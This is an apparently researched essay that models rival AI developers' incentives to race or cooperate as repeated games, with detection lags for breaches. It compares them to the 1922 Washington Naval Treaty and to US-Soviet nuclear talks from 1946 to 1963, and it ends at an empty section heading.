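# How long rival AI developers might take to move from competition to cooperation

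## What moving from competition to cooperation means, and how to time it

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They compete to build more capable systems, and their governments have a stake because a state that holds back its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. In 2026, the heads of several of the American companies also said they wanted common restraint, meaning they would all hold back on activities, such as large training runs, that a competitor could otherwise use to gain ground.

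Rivals have moved from competition to cooperation before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their strategic weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, points out that such agreements were hard to reach and that each relied on terms the parties could check. How long AI developers might take depends on what counts as cooperation and on the starting date.

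### Why developers race when each would rather slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. In its model, each of two firms earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, and every advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profit from the next advance, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

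*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, says that being first can bring patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and talent. A company that reduces its safety work to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The paper acknowledges that being first may not be an advantage, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and have done better than the pioneer in many markets.

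Other writers disagree about whether racing benefits the racer at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is not in the racer's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model in which each side expects to lose by racing but races anyway because coming second would be worse. If that model is right, showing developers that the race is bad for them will not stop it.

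### Four levels and four dates

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a promise on a company's website to a treaty with inspectors. Four levels cover the range:

1. Parallel unilateral steps. Each developer restrains itself and hopes that others will do likewise. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. No rival had to agree to anything.
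2. Voluntary joint commitments. The developers promise the same thing together, and nobody checks. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) proposed one: companies would agree to put resources into safety during development and to meet common standards before release.
3. Commitments checked by outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the example of an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor such as the organisation METR who works inside a company and tracks models that the public has not yet seen.
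4. Binding rules under a common body. Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close to this on paper. The United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

The dates that matter are the trigger (the event or proposal that made agreement a live question), the start of talks, the signature, and the first working checks on compliance. Not every level has all four. A unilateral step needs no talks or signature, so it can follow its trigger within days. A joint promise is complete once the parties have signed, but the two higher levels also need working checks, because until those are in place a party can break the deal undetected. A treaty may also have a separate date of entry into force, when it becomes legally binding on its parties.

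Estimates of the time from competition to cooperation depend on the level of cooperation and the starting date chosen. In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and begin a verified pause in 2035. Counting from September 2026, when Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing (slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up), the agreement takes about three years and the verified pause about nine. Counting from July 2019, when OpenAI published its call for cooperation on safety, they take ten and sixteen years. The 2026 date is better for timing a slowdown, because the 2019 proposal asked for more care but not for slower development. But someone asking how long companies need to agree on safety standards could fairly choose 2019.

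### The bargain as a game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why two parties can fail to reach an outcome that both want. Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to go slowly, and each privately decides whether to keep the deal or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
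| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by keeping the deal. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by keeping the deal. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both kept the deal.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result. Gan calculates the payoffs in a similar table from assumed values and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one races while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do, and Gan deducts more for racing than for pausing. The resulting payoffs are 3.2 for cheating, 2.5 for a kept deal, 1.0 for a mutual race and 0.6 for being cheated. The order is the same, but the gain from cheating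 on a deal is smaller. Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

Developers meet more than once, which changes the problem. Let the discount factor δ be the weight that a party gives today to a payoff one period ahead. It covers impatience and also the chance that there will be no next period. Suppose each side keeps the deal until the other breaks it and then races for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Keeping the deal is worth

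3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, and so when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A party that cares only about whether the game continues will keep the deal if it sees at least an even chance of another round. If the prize for cheating rises from 5 to 20, the threshold becomes (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19, or about 0.89. The prize might rise that much if a short burst of secret progress gave a commanding lead. With Gan's payoffs, the same formula gives a threshold of only 0.32. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how decisive a breakaway would be, which nobody has measured. Passing the threshold makes a kept deal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if each side expects the other to race, racing is still the best reply.

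### Detection lag

The calculation assumes that a breach comes to light after one period. Detection lag is the time a breach stays hidden, and a longer lag works like a lower discount factor. If each period is a month and δ = 0.9, a cheater who stays hidden for L months collects 5 in each of them and 1 a month afterwards, and the same algebra shows that the deal holds when 0.9ᴸ ≥ 0.5. The deal holds with a lag of six months, when the left side is 0.53, but fails with a lag of twelve months, when it is 0.28, even though payoffs and patience are unchanged. The break-even lag is about six and a half months. If cheating yields 20 a month instead of 5, the break-even lag falls to about one month.

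A monthly discount factor of 0.9 would be unusually steep for a company that was only discounting money. It makes more sense if the parties see about a one-in-ten chance each month that the race will end, in victory or disaster. At 0.99, the original deal could survive a lag of more than five years. How fast inspection must be therefore depends partly on how soon the parties expect the race to end.

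In more detailed models, too, the lag can determine whether pacing is sustainable, within limits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest models until it deploys them. If the risk of disaster is low enough, pacing can't be sustained however short the deployment lag is, and if the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. At risks in between, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is below a cutoff. A firm that abandons pacing gains a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the lag and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full-speed development. If g is one half, a six-month lag gives the firm three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. An embedded evaluator helps sustain pacing by shortening the lag.

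The time available to detect a breach may also shrink after a deal is signed. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind a paused leader and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both sides' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so secret work that began a year in would need only 8.6 months. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a breach would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates, but a shrinking window is plausible wherever a pause stops training and lets chip-building continue.

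Slow news that a rival has stopped racing also does damage. Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that if one firm stops first, its rival may not find out in time to respond, and endless racing can sustain itself. But when trust is moderate, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

### What the simple model leaves out

There are more than two frontier developers, so a deal among some of them can fail because of one that never signed. If one developer breaks the deal and another responds by racing, that also hurts those who kept to it. Researchers have begun to study races with more developers, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race game to any number of companies. Cooperation may still be possible with many developers. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping in time also holds for many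 firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops.

A race may also end, and the incentive to cooperate in a repeated game comes entirely from future rounds. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round has a prize of 4 and the whole race has a prize of 100. Unsafe development moves a player one and a half steps, while safe development moves it one. The game runs for at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each, for an average of nine. A player who thinks the finish is close has little to fear from retaliation. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must have a finish and think it may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, but they concede that very rapid progress would make it more like a game played once.

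A company may also underinvest in safety by mistake, or do something that a rival could read as either a breach or compliance, depending on how each understood the agreement. Under grim trigger, one misreading ends cooperation for good, so some forgiveness is useful in practice.

The table also includes only one deal, whereas real parties must choose among many. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* covers the case where both sides want an agreement but disagree about which one. Any such agreement is self-enforcing once made, but when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, each is tempted to hold out for better terms, which is one reason bargaining can be slow.

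### Five conditions for cooperation among companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the problem early on for AI companies in particular. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to something in the game above. The examples are from OpenAI's summary of their work.

| Condition | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side thinks it likelier that the other will keep the deal | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
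| Shared upside | The 3 for a kept deal rises | Risk and fraud specialists from different companies meet to improve their methods |
| Low exposure | The 0 for being cheated rises | The EU required lead-free solder, so a manufacturer that kept using lead was little threat to those that switched |
| Low advantage | The 5 for cheating falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits hardly any devices |
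| Shared downside | The 1 for a mutual race falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body |

In a single round, trust affects whether a company should keep a deal only after something else has changed the payoffs. Let p be the chance that the other side keeps the deal. Keeping it is worth 3p on average and cheating is worth 5p + (1 − p), which is larger for every p. If penalties or lost customers cut the prize for cheating from 5 to 2, keeping the deal becomes the better choice once p exceeds one half. Low exposure, meaning a small loss from being cheated, does not change the repeated-game threshold, but it matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to go first.

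Cooperation in the 2019 sense is narrower than pacing. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes as hard as it likes in research and sales. Under a common slowdown, it has to give up some speed, so the gain from cheating is probably larger and the third and fourth levels matter more. Askell and colleagues also expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder, because a small gap makes cheating more valuable and gives each company less reason to believe the others will hold back.

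## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1921-1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy took twelve weeks, from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922, to negotiate and sign a treaty limiting their capital ships. Capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but more thinly armoured battle cruisers, were the most powerful warships of the day, and three of the five countries were racing to build them.

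### The cost of the race

In 1916 President Woodrow Wilson signed a programme to build ten battleships and six battle cruisers, and he refused to cut it when the First World War ended. He told Americans they could either join the League of Nations or arm themselves for a world without it. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers in reply, and British admirals wanted new ships to keep their navy ahead of the others.

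John Maurer of the US Naval War College describes the cost of the naval race in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending. In 1921 Japan's economy shrank by more than 8% and Britain's by 9.7%. In December 1920 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, told colleagues that entering a shipbuilding contest with the United States would be their biggest decision since 1914. He feared American resources and worried that Washington would demand harsh terms on Britain's war debt. Newspapers that usually supported the navy called for cuts, and Lloyd George sent a new minister to the Admiralty with orders to make them.

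In the United States, which could best afford the race, the pressure to limit it came from the Senate. William Borah, a Republican who had fought against joining the League of Nations, wanted to show that staying out did not require a bigger navy. In December 1920 he proposed that the president invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing naval building. Warren Harding, the president-elect, was calling for "a big navy" that month. Congress adopted Borah's proposal by a large majority in 1921, and Harding sent the invitations.

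### Hughes's opening offer

Harding left the American plan to his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, who prepared it in secret with a few advisers. On the opening day, when the delegates expected a speech of welcome, Hughes named the ships that each of the three largest navies should give up.

The United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. Britain would stop work on four new ships and scrap 19 old ones. Japan would give up seven new ships, ten old ones and others it had not begun. The Associated Press (1921) put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. About 45% of that tonnage was American. Nobody would then build a capital ship for ten years.

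*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) records the speeches in which Hughes explained his reasoning. International conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had discussed armaments but produced only resolutions. Hughes argued that slowing the race by agreement wouldn't work, because each building programme provoked another and no country could be expected to stop alone. He therefore proposed that all three countries stop at once, roughly where they stood, and that their strength be measured by the tonnage of their capital ships.

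Two procedural choices probably saved time. Hughes postponed negotiations with France and Italy, which reduced the hardest bargaining to three parties. He also sent disputes over China and the Pacific to separate committees so that those disputes and the naval talks would not hold each other up.

### Japan's ratio and the intercepted telegrams

The American plan left Japan with about 60% of American tonnage, while Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70%. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the plan in principle and then asked for a little more than 60%. In his reply to the US ambassador in Tokyo, published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes called the 10:6 ratio essential. He said he had based it on the fleets as they were, including unfinished ships, rather than choosing it for Japan, and that on this basis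 the true figure was nearer 10:5. A freeze suits whoever is ahead, and counting unfinished ships suited the United States in particular. But if Japan could argue from its needs instead of its existing fleet, so could the others, and Hughes thought this would restart the race.

Hughes also knew more about Japan's position than Katō realized. The Cipher Bureau, a secret American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. According to American Heritage, Yardley later claimed that the Americans knew Japan would settle for 10:6 while it was still pressing for 10:7, so they only had to wait. The U.S. Army says his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. *The Black Chamber* (2021), the National Security Agency's own history, reports that some translations arrived late and repeated what was already in the newspapers,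 but that the decrypts did help American negotiators bring Japan to its minimum. Knowing the other side's minimum helps a negotiator tell when holding out for better terms is a bluff, but nobody knows how many weeks this saved.

In return for Japan giving way, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same rule for several of its islands. Hughes believed that Congress would never have paid for major bases there in peacetime, so he gave up little by agreeing to terms that helped Japan a great deal. Maurer thinks Japan came away dominant in the western Pacific.

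Settling a dispute over a single ship also took large concessions. Hughes's list would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Japan was determined to keep. Navy General Board, a naval history website, dates the deadlock to 30 November, after which the chief delegates met in person. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu*. In return, the United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, so the ten-year holiday had exceptions from the start.

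### The limits

The treaty's full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It lists the ships each country could keep at first and limits the total tonnage of the fleets that would eventually replace them. That limit was higher than the initial tonnage for some countries and lower for others.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Tonnage of those ships | Ceiling after replacement (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) |
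|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The replacement ceilings were in a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. No country could start building a capital ship until November 1931, apart from agreed exceptions that included some later construction by France and Italy.

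Hughes had also proposed total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France accepted a small share of capital ships but refused to go below 330,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, roughly double what it had. The final treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a country could build.

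### Why nobody needed inspectors

The treaty has no inspection clause. A capital ship was too big to hide easily and took years to build. The American battleship *Washington*, with a hull of some 30,000 tons, was begun in June 1919 and was still unfinished when the delegates signed in February 1922. If a government had secretly started such a ship, its rivals would have had time to respond before it was of any use, even if they had taken many months to discover it.

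The parties also agreed on terms that outsiders could check. The treaty named every ship a country could keep, so a rival could count ships instead of estimating a fleet's strength. A navy had to sink a surplus ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, it had to remove or destroy the ship's guns, ammunition and fire-control equipment, and either its side armour or its engines. Restoring a ship after that would have been slow and conspicuous.

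Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a new ship and when it laid the keel, and to give the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. Anyone who could see the hull could compare it with those figures. Hughes's plan set no limits on naval aircraft, because countries could convert commercial aircraft to military use so easily that limits seemed impracticable.

The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. The treaty measured a ship's weight when it was fully equipped but carried no fuel or reserve water for its boilers, and no observer would see a ship at sea in that condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that several parties eventually broke the agreement, some only in spirit and some outright. Japan later hid the guns and armour of its *Yamato*-class battleships, though it began building them only after the treaty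 had ended.

### The four dates

| Stage | Date | Months after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: Borah proposes a conference | December 1920 | 0 |
| Talks open | 12 November 1921 | 11 |
| Signature | 6 February 1922 | 14 |
| Entry into force | 17 August 1923 | 32 |
| First working check: deadline for disabling surplus ships | 17 February 1924 | 38 |

The talks took less than a tenth of the time from trigger to first check. The longest wait was for ratification. The US Senate consented seven weeks after the signing, but the treaty could not take effect until the last of the five countries had deposited its ratification.

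Some restraint came much sooner. The US Navy struck the unfinished *Washington* from its register two days after the signing and later sank it as a target. Rivals could see idle shipyards in 1922, so counting informal observation as a working check could move the last date about two years earlier. The trigger is also debatable. Counting from the end of the war in November 1918 instead of Borah's proposal would add about two years to every interval.

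### Competition moves to cruisers

After the treaty capped battleships, the navies competed in cruisers, and 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became the standard. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined to attend. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree after six weeks, mainly because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds and numbers of cruisers.

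The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 set total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. Its first article, which NavWeaps reproduces, also barred the parties from starting replacement battleships until the end of 1936. The Washington delegates had set no total limits on the smaller ships in 1922, and that gap lasted eight years. Finke expects a limit on the computing power used to train AI to leave a similar gap, since developers could still make progress through better data and algorithms.

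Under the Washington treaty, no country could end the limits before 31 December 1936, and any one of them could end the treaty for all by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits expired on the earliest possible date. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker successor in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. Finke cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason not to allow individual withdrawal from an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up. The limits lasted almost fifteen years from signature, but the fixed term gave opponents in the Japanese navy a date to work towards.

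### Changed incentives or a good offer

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht uses the treaty to argue that good proposals don't stop races until political incentives change. The naval race went on for years after the war despite its obvious cost. In his account, it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects governments to agree on AI the same way, in reaction to costs they can already see, and thinks advance work on a comprehensive treaty is mostly wasted.

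There is good evidence for this. British and Japanese leaders wanted relief from naval spending before Hughes offered it, and Lloyd George's government approved his plan quickly. According to the U.S. Navy's own history, Harding saw a political advantage in arms limitation, and the governments of Britain, France and Italy also faced voters hostile to defence spending. The treaty's end is consistent with this too. In the 1930s power in Japan passed to men who wanted a larger navy, and the limits lapsed although Japan still had financial reasons to keep them. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the treaty as prime minister, was resisting military spending as finance minister when rebellious soldiers murdered him in 1936.

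Borah's campaign explains why Harding had to make an offer, but a refusal would have solved his political problem almost as well as a treaty. Harding still wanted his six battle cruisers, and Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, didn't believe either Britain or Japan would accept the plan. If they refused, Harding could blame them and ask Congress for the ships. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it".

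Hughes contributed an offer that the others could accept quickly. He listed American ships to scrap, named the ships he wanted scrapped in return and started from existing fleets, which left the delegates to argue over a ratio, some island bases and the *Mutsu*. He made the offer in public, so a refusal would have been embarrassing. The threat behind it also mattered, since Britain and Japan knew that the United States could outbuild them. The failure at Geneva is some evidence that a wish to save money was not enough, although cruisers were a harder subject and two of the five powers stayed away.

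Leicht is probably right that Hughes would have failed without the change in incentives. If Hughes had proposed the same plan in 1919, he would have faced a president who was using the building programme to push his country into the League. But British leaders were already alarmed by the cost in December 1920, and it still took Borah's campaign and Hughes's plan to produce a treaty. Leicht recommends keeping narrow, workable proposals "in the drawer" for a crisis, and Hughes had one ready on the first morning of the conference.

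## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1946-1972

Almost 26 years passed between the United States' proposal for international control of atomic energy, in June 1946, and its first agreements with the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons (those meant to strike the other side's homeland), in May 1972. But the two governments agreed on an emergency communications link within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in July 1963 they and Britain negotiated a ban on most kinds of nuclear tests in ten days.

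Disputes over inspection account for much of the delay, and the two quick agreements needed no inspectors. In 1946 nobody could count a country's atomic bombs, or find the plants that made them, without going there, and Joseph Stalin let few foreigners into the Soviet Union. The naval powers had not faced this problem in 1921, because they could count each other's battleships from outside.

### The plans of 1946

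When the war ended, only the United States had atomic bombs. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control them, and the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. Acheson's committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a public power company. They included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and, according to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto.

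The Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, assumed that inspectors could not reliably police atomic industries in national hands. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run licensed power stations. Any dangerous work outside the authority would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed.

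President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies, and added penalties. In his 14 June speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

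Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. The United States would have given up its bombs before any inspector entered the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits to a survey while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans could then have quit the plan and kept the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium resources and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

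Much of the argument was about the veto, but it probably mattered less. Zaidi and Dafoe note that if a major power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be a threat of war, with or without a Security Council vote. But for the Soviet Union, giving up the veto meant submitting to an organisation in which most members sided with the United States.

The American monopoly also weakened support in Washington for international control. In 1944 the senior science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Many policymakers expected the lead to last much longer, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, so they had little reason to trade that lead away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

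Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

A fairer sequence of stages would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a Soviet scientist warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any checks. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, and there is little sign that Stalin expected or wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have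 given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better policymaking alone to overcome.

### The unwritten moratorium

Public fear of fallout revived the question. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed an end to nuclear tests as part of a larger disarmament plan.

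For more than three years Western governments refused to separate a test ban from other disarmament measures. They dropped this condition in January 1959, but the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, reimposed it for several months in 1961. Hughes had avoided this problem in 1921 by keeping other disputes out of the naval talks.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. The two countries kept testing but agreed to a conference of scientists from both blocs, which met in Geneva that July and August. The scientists proposed about 170 listening posts on land. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists expected such a network to detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground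 explosions down to five kilotons.

The day after the scientists finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year. All three powers hurried through their last tests that autumn, and after 3 November 1958 none of them tested for almost three years. Each made public statements with its own conditions, but they signed no agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing again, and Khrushchev promised not to resume unless the West did.

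By the spring of 1960 the negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground nuclear tests, and they planned to suspend those as well. The leaders still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, sent to gather information that the Soviet Union kept secret, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

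France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union warned that French tests might force it to resume testing. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, it announced that it would, and it tested two days later. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962. In *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a State Department collection of documents, the American official Herbert Scoville estimates that the Soviet Union had been preparing the logistics for new tests since the spring of 1961 and had continued designing weapons since 1958.

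The Soviet Union did not test in secret during the moratorium, but it did prepare to resume testing, which nobody had promised not to do. This gained it several months on the United States, which had prepared less. A pause in AI training runs that still allowed other research and chip-building could have the same weakness. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed, which seems right. The powers began it within eight months of the Soviet announcement, far faster than they could have agreed on a treaty, but any of them could end it in a day.

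### Three inspections a year or seven

Listening posts could detect a large explosion, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union first demanded a veto over such visits and later offered no more than three a year. American officials started at 20, came down to between eight and ten, and finally proposed seven. According to Burr and Montford, President John F. Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

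The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. Suppose that a cheater hides ten tests among 100 such events and that inspectors choose sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 84/94) ≈ 0.53

with seven inspections, and about 0.27 with three. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites, and better instruments would leave fewer tremors unexplained, so both chances should have been higher. A government that could not afford to be caught might have hesitated at either number. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state from 1959, was willing to accept an imperfect system for this reason, but conservative Republicans in the Senate were not, and a treaty needed two thirds of the Senate's votes.

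Soviet leaders had another reason to resist inspections. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver. Soviet suspicion of inspections also had some basis, since Eisenhower hoped they would help to open up Soviet society. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe the general problem that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

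New American data from underground tests suggested that the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. This badly damaged the talks in late 1959. Burr and Montford say the finding later proved wrong.

### Pugwash and the black boxes

Scientists also tried to resolve the deadlock outside official talks. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, brought together scientists from both blocs who spoke as individuals but often advised their governments. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed reducing the need for on-site inspections by using "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that a host country could not tamper with unnoticed. In December, Khrushchev took up the idea and offered three of these stations, along with two or three inspections a year.

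Informal contacts could also mislead. Khrushchev believed American officials had privately indicated that a few inspections would be enough, though one of those he named, the negotiator Arthur Dean, denied it. When the United States then asked for eight or more, Khrushchev felt tricked into a concession he had struggled to persuade his colleagues to accept. Pugwash gave both governments a technical option and people who understood it, but it could not commit either government to a number of inspections.

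### Leaving underground tests out

The Cuban missile crisis made leaders on both sides more willing to negotiate. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for nearly two weeks. Finke cites a report that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more.

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to transmit and decode. The United States proposed better communications at the Geneva disarmament talks in December 1962, and on 20 June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct teletype link, usually called the hotline. It entered service on 30 August. Neither country had to give up any weapons, and each could check that the link worked without relying on the other's word.

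A full test ban remained out of reach. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Western governments had offered a treaty that left out underground tests. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, then proposed it himself on 2 July. Both sides accepted that their own instruments could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so a ban limited to those tests did not require them to settle whether to allow three inspections or seven.

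Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. Their governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* attributes the speed of the talks partly to eight years of earlier discussion, which had clarified each side's views and narrowed their differences.

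Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing if it built a bomb anyway. China and France refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and both countries later tested in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the treaty on conditions that included continued nuclear testing and better American monitoring. The Senate consented by 80 votes to 19.

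The limited ban ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but it made underground tests routine and did little to stop the superpowers from improving their weapons. Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the treaty forbade. The National Security Archive (2013) describes an understanding that spared both governments public criticism over these possible breaches. The arrangement was not very honest, but the treaty might have collapsed if each side had treated every accidental leak as a betrayal.

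### Osgood's small steps and Kennedy's speech

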